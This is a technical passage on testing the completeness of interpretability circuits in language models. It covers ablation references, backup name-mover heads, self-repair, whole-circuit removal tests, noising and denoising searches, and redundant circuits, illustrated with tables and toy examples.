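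Some component has to register where "and" is. Wang and colleagues average each head's output separately for each template, and "and" is in the same place in every prompt from a template. A head that only marks the name next to "and" would produce much the same output on all of these prompts, so its average would preserve the signal. Replacing the head's output with that average would change almost nothing, and no choice of K could reveal that the circuit lacks the head. Finding such a head would require reference prompts in which the position of "and" varies.

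None of these studies removed one of the greedy sets from the model and then looked for the heads that kept the model working. The heads they identify were active in the intact model or connected by its weights. Any of them might therefore contribute to the gap of 3.09, but there is no direct evidence that any does.

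## Tracing a gap to its cause

A large incompleteness score shows that the circuit and the full model react differently to the same removal, but not why. The circuit may lack a component that acts in the intact model, or a backup that starts to act only after the removal. It may contain a component that does harm once the complement is gone. The gap can also come from the measurement, if the replacement values are poor or there are too few prompts. Each of these five causes has its own check:

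| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Rescore K on new prompts, with new averages | The gap shrinks to about its standard error |
| Poor ablation reference | Repeat the removal with different reference prompts | The gap changes by much more than its standard error |
| Missing component that normally acts | Restore it to the damaged circuit, then hold it at its intact output in the damaged model | Restoring it narrows the gap, and holding it changes little |
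| Missing backup | The same two steps | Restoring it narrows the gap, and holding it lowers the model's score |
| Harmful member of the circuit | Delete it from the circuit but leave it in the model | The gap narrows |

To hold a component at its intact output, the tester replaces the component's output after the removal with its output on the same prompt before the removal. This has no effect on a component whose output the removal doesn't change, but it prevents a backup component from compensating for the removal.

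Several causes can contribute to one gap. Noise and a poor reference are worth checking for first, because neither check requires guessing which component is responsible.

### Noise and replacement values

Looking for a cause brings back the selection problem from the search for K. If a tester restores each of the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit in turn, about six irrelevant ones will seem to matter at the 5% significance level. The best candidates therefore need retesting on another set of fresh prompts. Resample ablation also adds noise. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacement outputs from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average these removed the ablated layer's effect on the answer, but the result varied a lot between replacements.

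A poor reference can make a gap too small or too large. The gap is too small if the replacement values still contain information that the knockout should remove. This happened in the early analysis of the indirect object task, which averaged over the task's own prompts. When the researchers knocked out a duplicate token head, the average still contained the information that a token had been repeated, so later heads kept working and the knockout hid the head's contribution.

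Such averages can also preserve the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the name and the place where it first occurred. They fitted the score as 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), where each signal is +1 if correct and −1 if inverted, so position has more than twice the weight of the name. The position signal is constant across prompts with the names in the same order, so averaging over only those prompts preserves it.

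*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes two reference errors of its own. Its sentence-labelling task gave Qwen3-4B a dozen examples with arbitrary labels, either symbols such as "foo" and "bar" or rare words such as "zorp" and "quil". The study kept 67 named heads and replaced the output of every other head at the final position, where the model gives its answer.

It first used averages taken over ordinary text. With rare-word labels, the score fell from 1.13 to −0.79, but it was about as low with a random set of heads (−0.83) or with none (−0.82). These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' own outputs than averages over the task's prompts were, so they disrupted the later layers regardless of which heads were kept. Since the scores didn't distinguish the proposed circuit from a random set, they couldn't be used to identify what the circuit was missing.

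The second error came from the order of the prompts in the data. Each set of sentences appeared several times in a row with different labels, and the study took its resampled outputs from the next prompt. When the labels were symbols or rare words, the next prompt had the same sentences with another pair of invented labels, so the resampled outputs supported the right answer. For labels with a meaning, such as "animal" and "food", it often had the same sentences with the two labels swapped, so the outputs supported the wrong answer. After the study corrected this, one circuit's score on symbol labels fell from 0.49 above the intact model's to 0.28 below it.

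A quick way to check for leaks is to replace every head and see whether the score stays well above zero. In the corrected study, this score was −0.14 for symbols and 0.19 for rare words. But this check would not have caught the leak in the indirect object analysis, because averaged name movers can't output the right name even if the averaged duplicate token heads still signal a repeat. To detect that leak, a tester could knock out only the heads that detect the repetition and check whether the name movers still avoid the repeated name.

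### How the backup name movers came to light

Most classes in the indirect object circuit have several heads, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they might have missed some heads that do the same job as ones they had found. They knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then applied *path patching* to the damaged model to find out which heads were now producing the answer.

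Path patching measures the effect of one head on a chosen target while blocking any effect that passes through other heads. With the logits as the target, it works like this:

1. Run the model on an indirect object prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and record every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the indirect object prompt again. Replace the chosen head's output with its output on the three-name prompt, and hold every other head at its recorded output. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute.
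3. Measure how much the logit difference has changed.

Wang and colleagues averaged the change over more than 200 pairs of prompts. To find backups, they kept the name movers knocked out and measured the direct effect of every other head.

Heads that had raised the score only slightly before the knockout became the main contributors after it. Wang and colleagues classified the eight that belonged to no other class and had effects above 2% as backup name movers. They call this choice arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Some S-inhibition heads also had positive direct effects after the knockout.

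The drop was small partly because other heads did more of the copying and partly because the negative name movers lowered the score less. One of them, head 10.7, switched to raising it.

A missing head in an early layer may have no direct effect on the logits, so path patching should target the heads it would feed. Wang and colleagues found the duplicate token and induction heads by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, which determine what those heads copy. Repeating this experiment with one of the greedy sets knocked out would show whether other heads still supply information about the repeated name.

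### Telling a backup from an ordinary omission

A head that matters in the damaged model may have mattered just as much before the damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each head's effect twice and rank heads by the growth:

growth(u) = effect of removing u after K is gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

The effect is the size of the change in the logits across the whole vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Measuring it takes two runs over the prompts per head plus two shared runs, so testing the 141 heads other than the name movers takes 284 runs. The second measurement is necessary because Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant head, and the same effect when removed alone.

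With the three name movers as K, this ranking placed a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking based only on the intact model did so 67% of the time, and one based only on effects after the removal did so 76% of the time. Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads, at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage. With these sets, the ranking placed the backup higher only 40% of the time on average, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general.

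Gong and colleagues tested whether the heads they had found were responsible for the recovery by holding them at their intact outputs. In their setup, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight fixed in this way lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The table compares other sets of eight heads. Its middle column gives |D(K) − D(∅)|, the absolute change in the signed gap when the name movers are removed.

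| Heads added to a circuit without backups | Change in the gap | Further loss when held at intact outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – |
| Eight with the largest growth | 0.24 | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
| Eight with the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 | 0.03 ± 0.08 |
| Eight random heads | 0.50 | 0.27 ± 0.37 |

Adding the heads with the largest effects after the name movers are removed brings the circuit closest to the model. But holding those heads at their intact outputs has almost no effect, so they don't compensate for the missing name movers. A tester who added heads until the gap closed could easily choose the wrong ones. The documented circuit, with its own backups, scores 0.30 on the same measure, so the eight heads that Wang and colleagues chose don't account for the whole response either.

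The growth ranking is less reliable outside this case. Gong and colleagues compared it with the loss from holding each head at its intact output, using 12 sets of heads that included other functional classes. The two agreed in direction for 11 of the sets, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The ranking can suggest candidates, but each one still needs to be tested by holding it at its intact output.

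### Self-repair in other models

This compensation is called *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, while late MLPs that normally lower this logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

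Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any form of dropout, and they say this disproves the guess. Their finding shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. Testing that would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward the same robustness.

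In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads and tested the models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for one model. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. An average over prompts can therefore hide both failed and excessive repair.

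Some self-repair comes from the final layer norm rather than from another component taking over. The layer norm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. If the rescaling differs between the damaged circuit and the damaged model, it can produce a gap that isn't caused by a missing head.

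A tester can check for rescaling by holding the scaling factors at their values from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues did this, the documented backup name movers kept about 80% of their growth, and the ranking's success rate rose from 94% to 98%. Rescaling therefore doesn't explain most of the backups' growth.

Another source of self-repair is a component that normally opposes the one removed. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Deleting the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Suppose a circuit contains the first component but not the second, and x is 1:

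| Removed subset K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | D(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| The first component | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit loses 1 and the model only 0.3 because the circuit lacks a suppressor that acts in the intact model. The difference resembles the effect of a backup taking over, but the model has no second route. The sign of D(∅) shows that the suppressor is missing, because the circuit starts with a higher score than the model.

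Rushing and Nanda traced some of this opposition to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved differ between prompts, so a neuron found on a few examples may not explain the average gap.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is a change in components that were already responding to the removed signal. Most of their evidence comes from a task in which four larger models judge statements true or false. Instead of deleting the one or two neurons that carry much of the answer, they moved them gradually from their value on a true statement to their value on the matching false one, or the reverse. They call the position on this scale the dose, λ, which runs from +1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (fully reversed). They then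 fitted the contribution of each later component as a straight line:

E(λ) = a + γλ

If a component switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution would stay level at first and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the component supported the answer more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. This rules out a sudden switch for most of these components, although Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves might also fit. The lines no longer hold outside the range from +1 to −1.

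On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation all change a component's output by an amount the experimenter hasn't chosen, and the amount of apparent repair depends partly on the size of that change. Layer norm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the part of the data that Ahmad and colleagues checked. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two figures may not be comparable, because deleting a signal usually shrinks the residual stream and reversing it may not.

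The measurements by Gong and colleagues fit a gradual response better than a switch. The documented backups already contributed 0.57 before the removal, and their response increased as more name movers were removed. A head can have a negative slope and still contribute positively in the intact model, because its contribution there is a + γ.

### Whether a backup belongs in the circuit

The formal completeness criterion requires a circuit to include every backup that affects the score after some removal. Gong and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that a circuit should still explain the model under the intervention used to test it. Including backups also matters in practice. Someone who wants to stop GPT-2 small from copying names might remove the three name movers, and would wrongly expect this to work if the circuit left out the backups.

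The argument against including a component that does nothing on the task is that a circuit is meant to explain what the model does there. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin's toy circuit failed the test although it contained everything the intact model used. Rushing and Nanda add that an ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce. Training never prepared the model for such states, so some of what looks like repair may be an uninteresting side effect. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the original layer or the compensating ones should be held responsible for the output. They suggest using the theory of actual causality, which deals with how to determine which events caused a particular outcome.

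This dispute depends largely on whether the damaged state resembles anything that happens on real inputs. Some evidence suggests that it does for the backup name movers. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes move names on more general text even when nothing has been removed. The heads also began moving names when given the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. They may therefore act as backups only on prompts where earlier heads have already moved the name.

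The objection is also weaker for these heads because they contribute to the task even in the intact model. Their direct contribution of 0.57 is more than a fifth of the intact score of 2.57 in the same experiment, so a circuit without them leaves out part of the ordinary computation. Whether to include a head that contributes nothing until the model is damaged depends on whether the circuit is supposed to explain only the intact model or also its response to interventions. A report can serve both purposes by listing such heads separately and giving the gap with and without them.

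### When the fault lies inside the circuit

Here, a member of the circuit is harmful if it makes the circuit match the model less closely. Lowering the task score isn't enough, because the negative name movers do that in the full model too.

The tester looks for a harmful member v by deleting it from the circuit only and comparing F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) with F(M \ K). Adding v to K would instead remove it from both the circuit and the full model. In the toy model with the constant pair, either deleting the +1 node or adding the −1 node closes the gap. The tester can choose between these repairs by knocking out both nodes together in the full model. If the score stays the same, the pair doesn't contribute to the task and the smaller circuit is the better account. If the score changes, at least one of the nodes does something that the circuit should include.

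Before deleting v, the tester should also compare how v behaves in the damaged circuit and in the damaged model, because a sound component can produce the wrong output when its inputs are wrong. For instance, duplicate token head 3.0 attends differently in the circuit because of changes in earlier layers, so deleting the head would hide the fault instead of repairing it. A deletion that narrows the gap for one K can widen it for others, so the tester should rescore the other subsets with large gaps.

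### Searching the complement layer by layer

In a large model, testing every outside component separately is slow and can miss those that matter only as a group. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* instead started with bands of layers. It left the named heads in place, replaced all the other heads in one band at the final position, and measured how much the score changed. A tester could run the same search with a subset K of the circuit knocked out throughout, which the study did not do.

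In Qwen3-4B, the largest loss came from layers 20 to 27, where replacing the unnamed heads lowered the score by 0.34 for symbol labels and 0.67 for rare words. The study then replaced each of the band's 256 heads separately and found eight unnamed ones whose replacement clearly lowered the score. Four of them read the labels of matching examples, as many heads in the circuit already did. Adding these eight, plus four heads from earlier layers, brought the circuit to 79 heads. The loss from replacing the band's remaining unnamed heads fell to 0.07 for symbol labels and 0.10 for rare words.

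The search also showed why the tester should measure whole bands as well as single heads. In layers 22 and 23, replacing all the unnamed heads together lowered the rare-word score by 0.36, but the effects of replacing them one at a time added up to a loss of only 0.01. Replacing some of these heads raised the score when the others were intact, but not when the others had also been replaced.

In layers 0 to 19, by contrast, the search found almost no individual heads to add. Only one of the 640 heads had an effect beyond −0.03, and adding the four with the largest effects didn't close the gap. The study attributes the remaining loss to hundreds of heads that each contribute a few thousandths. A gap can therefore be real even when it can't be traced to particular components.

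Changing the labels revealed many more omissions. When the labels were the category names, such as "animal" and "food", the study ran each prompt a second time with the two words exchanged, to separate the part of the score that follows the examples from the part that follows the words' meanings. The heads found with arbitrary labels preserved only about 0.70 of the 2.86 that came from following the examples. Further searches on these prompts added 73 heads in layers 16 to 27 and 37 in layers 28 to 35, although the study had predicted at most ten in the later layers.

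Many of the new heads attend to the same places when the labels are arbitrary, but they barely affect the answer in that case. The study suggests that far more heads can copy a familiar word to the output than an invented one. With all 189 heads included, the circuit preserved the part of the score that follows the examples to within the margin of error. A test that used only arbitrary labels wouldn't have found most of the missing heads.

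With arbitrary labels, however, the larger circuit did much better than the model it was meant to explain. These are the scores under resample ablation:

| Heads kept at the final position | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The reason is that many of the omitted heads are suppressors. Replacing the omitted heads in layers 20 to 27 raised the score by 0.40 for symbols and 0.99 for rare words, and replacing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. Only the omitted heads in layers 0 to 19 helped the score, by 0.07 and 0.17. The searches selected heads mainly by how much their removal lowered the score, which would tend to leave suppressors out.

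The 189-head circuit is not complete by Wang and colleagues' definition. Its faithfulness gap alone is 0.89 for symbols and 1.26 for rare words, larger than the intact model's scores and about three times the gaps of the 79-head circuit. The study calls the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates because removing the other heads there no longer lowers the score. But omitted heads that suppress an answer in the intact model are also missing components, so a search for omissions has to look for both increases and decreases in the score.

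## Removing the whole circuit at once: the cheaper test and what it misses

Instead of searching over K, many later papers knock out the entire circuit and check that the rest of the model can no longer do the task. Yu and colleagues, who distrust random samples of subsets, took this test from earlier work on pruning networks, and Chen and colleagues adopted it too.

Removing the whole circuit takes one run over the prompts, whereas a single greedy step on a circuit of 1,000 edges would take about 2,000. If the rest of the model can still do the task, the circuit has clearly left something out.

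### The case K = C

Whole-circuit removal is the completeness test with K set to C. Nothing remains of the circuit, so its score is F(∅), the score with every component knocked out. What remains of the model is the complement, and the signed gap becomes

D(C) = F(M \ C) − F(∅)

If the complement scores well above F(∅), the circuit fails the full test too, because the definition requires a small gap for every K. But passing the whole-circuit test shows a small gap only when K is the whole circuit. Faithfulness covers the case where K is empty, so the two results together leave every other subset untested.

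Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, turn this gap into a ratio:

completeness = [F(M \ C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

The numerator is D(C). If the full model scores 4, the complement 1.2 and the fully ablated model 0.5, the ratio is 0.7/3.5, or 0.2. The ratio is 0 for a perfect circuit and 1 for a circuit whose removal changes nothing. Their faithfulness ratio has F(C) in place of F(M \ C), and its best value is 1. Subtracting F(∅) matters because a fully ablated model may still be biased toward one answer, so its score needn't be zero.

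Arora and colleagues applied both ratios to Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They ranked individual MLP neurons by estimated effect on the logit difference and kept the highest-ranked ones. With about 200 neurons, both ratios were nearly perfect on average across four kinds of sentence, so removing those neurons did about as much damage as removing every neuron. This leaves open whether other neurons could fill in for some of the 200 while the rest still worked.

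Readers have to check what each paper means by "completeness", because the best value may be high or low:

| Paper | What it reports | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gap between the damaged circuit and the damaged model | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Accuracy of the complement | Chance |
| Arora and colleagues | Share of the score that the complement keeps | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Change in the model's output after the removal, as KL divergence | High |
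| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Accuracy of the complement, and a "completeness" figure | 0 for accuracy, 1 for completeness |

Another weakness of Chen and colleagues' measure is that it compares the complement with the intact model rather than with a fully ablated one, so removing the circuit can change the output a lot while the complement keeps some of its ability.

### Training a circuit to pass

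Yu and colleagues built the removal test into their search method, DiscoGP. For each connection in the model, and optionally for each weight, DiscoGP learns whether to keep it or set it to zero. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. One is low when the circuit alone gives the model's answer, one is low when the circuit is small, and the third is the completeness loss:

L = −Σₓ Σⱼ (1/n) log p(yⱼ | x)

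Here x runs over the prompts, yⱼ over the n candidate answers, and p is the probability that the complement gives each answer.

For two names, the loss on one prompt is smallest, at 0.69, when the complement gives each name a probability of one half. It rises to 1.20 if the complement gives either name 0.9. The target is therefore a complement that favors neither name, because one that reliably picks the wrong name still has information about the right one. Accuracy is a worse guide here, since 10% accuracy would rank above 50% if lower accuracy counted as better.

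Yu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, on grammatical agreement ("Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves") and on facts such as capital cities. They compared DiscoGP with several methods, including ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time if the output barely changes. Each cell gives the accuracy of the circuit alone and then of its complement, in percent:

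| Task | ACDC | DiscoGP, edges only | DiscoGP, edges and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 51.6, 50.6 | 100, 57.5 | 100, 49.2 |
| Agreement | 85.2, 54.6 | 95.5, 21.0 | 98.0, 26.0 |
| Facts | 0.1, 5.0 | 96.6, 0.34 | 98.5, 0.31 |

DiscoGP's circuits do the tasks almost perfectly, and their complements mostly can't. The complements' agreement scores of 21% and 26% are harder to interpret. If the score measures a choice between two words, as the examples suggest, both are well below chance, so those complements still distinguish the right word from the wrong one.

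On the indirect object task, zeroing the edges in ACDC's circuit, 2.45% of the model's total, leaves the complement at chance. The circuit therefore passes the removal test, with a smaller margin of error than the edges-only DiscoGP circuit, but it also performs at chance on its own. This means a low complement score can reflect general damage. A useful control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen edges and check that the model still works.

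A harsher ablation makes the faithfulness test harder to pass, because the circuit has to work in a more damaged model, but it makes the removal test easier to pass. Yu and colleagues prefer zeros because other replacement values preserve too much of the original. On the indirect object task, the edge values had a cosine similarity with the originals of 0.94 after mean ablation and 0.996 after resampling from a matched prompt, compared with 0.60 for an unrelated sentence. However, a component's average output could account for much of that similarity without carrying any information about which name is right.

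Training on the completeness loss also means the removal test is no longer an independent check. Testing on new prompts can show whether the result generalises to other sentences, but not what happens when a different set of components is removed.

### A shared early step

Suppose a component s computes information and passes it to two others, r₁ and r₂. Either one is enough to produce the answer, but both depend on s. The proposed circuit is C = {s, r₁}.

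| Removed subset K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s and r₁ (the whole circuit) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful. Removing all of it leaves r₂ without input, so the model fails and the circuit passes the removal test. But removing r₁ alone leaves the model at 1 and the circuit at 0, which is the largest gap possible here.

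In the two-route example that motivated the original criterion, removing the whole circuit revealed the second route because that route shared nothing with the first. The test detects omitted components that can work without the circuit, but it misses those that depend on any part of it, and most components in a deep network depend on earlier ones.

DiscoGP's losses even favour the incomplete circuit, because {s, r₁} is smaller than {s, r₁, r₂} while the two are equally faithful and their complements perform the task equally badly. More generally, a circuit can pass the removal test just by including one component that every route depends on. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP may be such a component on the indirect object task, since knocking it out reversed the sign of the logit difference.

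The naive 13-head circuit for that task would probably pass as well. It lacks the backup name movers but contains the S-inhibition heads they rely on, so removing the whole circuit would not reveal that the backups are missing.

### Zero accuracy after removal

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports some of the cleanest results on the removal test. In its main task, the model has to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The study used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models, using prompts with words of different frequencies. When each circuit was removed, the model's accuracy was 0% for 69 of them and 0.44%, or one prompt in 225, for the other six.

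These results make it unlikely that the models have a separate copying route that works without any of the circuit's edges, but they don't rule out a route missing from the circuit that shares an early step with it. This study removes edges rather than whole components, but the same problem arises. If the circuit contains the edge that feeds s, cutting it leaves the edges through r₂ intact but removes the information they carry.

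The study's comparisons make such omissions plausible. It extracted three circuits for each model and word frequency, using new words and prompts for each circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's prompts. Most circuits therefore lack many edges that other, equally accurate circuits use. Removing any one circuit brings accuracy to about zero, so the others presumably can't work without the edges they share with it.

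Those shared edges alone aren't enough in the larger models. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to the circuits for all four word frequencies and a mixed control reached 12% accuracy, compared with 88% for the full circuits. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the difference. The shared edges include many from previous token heads, which feed the induction heads that do the copying. The counterexample also has a common early step followed by partly interchangeable later ones.

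The study lists three possible sources of the variation: an unstable search procedure, several minimal circuits, and real redundancy in the model. It notes that only targeted removal of parts of several circuits would give evidence specific to redundancy. The full completeness test is one way to do this removal.

A score of 0% can also hide a weaker contribution from the complement. The model gets a prompt right only if the target is its top choice among all words, so a complement that raises the target from thousandth place to second still scores zero. The target's logit would show the difference.

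The problem is more serious in the study's second task, where the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to at most 0.89%, although chance is 50%. This is probably because the replacement values came from the same prompt with the subject's number switched, so the removed edges carry evidence for the wrong verb instead of no evidence.

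Suppose the circuit adds 3 to the score and a missing route adds 1. After the switch, the circuit contributes −3 and the total is −2, so the model picks the wrong verb and the circuit passes. With a neutral replacement, the total would be 1, the model would still pick the right verb, and the test would expose the missing route. For a two-way choice, the removal test needs replacement values that favour neither answer.

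### Why searches for circuits lose OR routes

The kinds of omission this test misses depend partly on how researchers find circuits. Chen and colleagues compare two ways of testing an edge, each using a normal prompt and a corrupted version with a different answer.

- **Noising** starts from the normal run and gives one edge the value it has in the corrupted run. If the output changes, the edge goes into the circuit.
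- **Denoising** starts from the corrupted run and restores one edge to its normal value. Again, the edge goes into the circuit if the output changes.

Most search methods use noising. The two procedures find different things when a second edge, b, contributes to the same result as a:

| How a and b combine | Noising a | Denoising a |
|---|---|---|
| AND: both are necessary | 1 → 0, found | 0 → 0, missed |
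| OR: either is enough | 1 → 1, missed | 0 → 1, found |
| ADDER: each adds 0.5 | 1 → 0.5, found | 0 → 0.5, found |

Noising misses an edge into an OR gate because the other edge is enough to produce the output. Denoising misses an edge into an AND gate because restoring it has no effect while the other edge is still corrupted.

Which of the two edges a search finds depends on the method. ACDC tests edges in order and keeps whichever of a and b it tests second, because corrupting that edge breaks the answer once the other has been discarded. Edge Pruning learns a mask over all edges at once. It also keeps only one of the pair, since a small, faithful circuit needs only one, and the mask's starting values determine which. EAP (edge attribution patching) finds neither, because it uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all other edges are intact. Chen and colleagues confirmed all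 three predictions on a one-layer toy transformer with two heads.

Their remedy is to run both tests, noising and denoising. The modified ACDC adds the changes in the two runs and compares the total with its threshold. The modified EAP adds two gradient estimates, and the modified Edge Pruning learns a mask for each direction and averages them. Running both tests adds roughly a second search. Comparing the two results also shows which type of gate each edge belongs to. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

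Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: indirect objects, grammatical agreement, and a task in which "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" should continue with a later year. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected, since EAP otherwise finds no OR edges. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, and more faithful for EAP. Circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful.

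They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. Using both tests lowered this count for every method, task and size. These are the reductions on the indirect object task:

| Edges in each circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the larger reductions in larger circuits to the greater number of OR gates, but larger circuits also have more edges on which they can differ. Two circuits of 5,000 edges can differ on up to 10,000. As a share of the maximum, the reduction for Edge Pruning hardly grows, from 4.2% for circuits of 100 edges to 5.1% for circuits of 5,000.

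Agreement between seeds is also weak evidence of completeness, because a search can make the same omission every time. EAP's circuits varied least of the three, even though EAP in its usual form misses OR gates entirely.

The main limitation is that Chen and colleagues checked completeness by removing the whole circuit and did not search over K. In the example with the shared early step, denoising would find r₂, because restoring its output in the corrupted run produces the answer. The combined method would give a better circuit than noising alone, but both circuits would pass the removal test, so the test would not show the improvement.

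### When the redundancy is nested

The combined search can still leave out a redundant component. Chen and colleagues assume in their proofs that each gate feeds directly into the output. Suppose instead that the answer requires two jobs. Either a₁ or a₂ can do the first, and either b₁ or b₂ the second. The modified ACDC considers them in this order:

1. Corrupting a₁ changes nothing, because a₂ does the same job. Restoring a₁ in the corrupted run also changes nothing, because neither b₁ nor b₂ is working there. The search drops a₁, which leaves it corrupted in the normal run and restored in the corrupted one.
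2. Corrupting a₂ now breaks the answer, so a₂ stays.
3. Corrupting b₁ changes nothing. But a₁ is working in the corrupted run, so restoring b₁ completes the answer, and b₁ stays.
4. The search keeps b₂ for the same reason.

The resulting circuit, {a₂, b₁, b₂}, is faithful. It also passes the removal test, because removing it from the model leaves no component that can do the second job. Removing only a₂ from both the model and the circuit reveals that the circuit is missing a₁, because the model can still use a₁ and the circuit can't.

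This arrangement may be common. In the graphs that Chen and colleagues drew for the indirect object task, AND gates usually join heads from different functional classes, while OR gates join heads from the same class. Induction heads, for instance, depend on both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. If several heads in each class can do the same job, the circuit has OR gates feeding an AND gate.

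### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits that do the same task. They added a penalty to DiscoGP's edge losses for reusing any edge from an earlier circuit. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500. Each was 100% accurate when all other edges were set to zero, but the two shared only 96 edges. Their complements scored 46.2% and 45.8%, close to chance, so both circuits also passed the removal test.

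In 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks and task variants overlapped by 5% to 11%, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit. Without the penalty, 20 runs from different random starting points still had only 20 edges in common.

Other search methods gave varied circuits too. ACDC visits the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order, and changing that order gave circuits that averaged 353 edges but shared only 174. This fits the OR-gate account, in which the order determines which partner stays in the circuit.

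Two such circuits, A and B, provide a candidate for K without any search. Let K be the part of A that is not in B. Removing K from A leaves only the overlap, while removing it from the model leaves all of B in place:

gap = |F(A ∩ B) − F(M \ K)|

If A is complete, this gap must be small, which means that either the overlap can do the task almost alone or B stops working when the rest of the model is switched on around it. If neither is true, A is incomplete. The check takes two runs, and any study that repeats its circuit search with several seeds already has the circuits needed for it.

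Little overlap between circuits therefore isn't enough to show that a circuit is incomplete. In the indirect object case, the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits were over 90% accurate by themselves. Their presence in every circuit isn't a coincidence, since 20 random circuits of that size would be expected to have no edges in common. This result suggests that the circuits share a small core and differ mainly in their other edges, although *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that they don't converge on a common core.

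Starting from the 11 edges, the study found a circuit of three that was 86.7% accurate. They form a single path, from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to head 10.7, and from 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which in the intact model lowers the logit of the right name. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no signal about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the logit of every name it attends to. "John" occurs twice, so its logit would fall more than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method quite different from the one Wang and colleagues described.

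This tiny circuit is a real case of passing the removal test and failing the full one. The study cut its edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges cut from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

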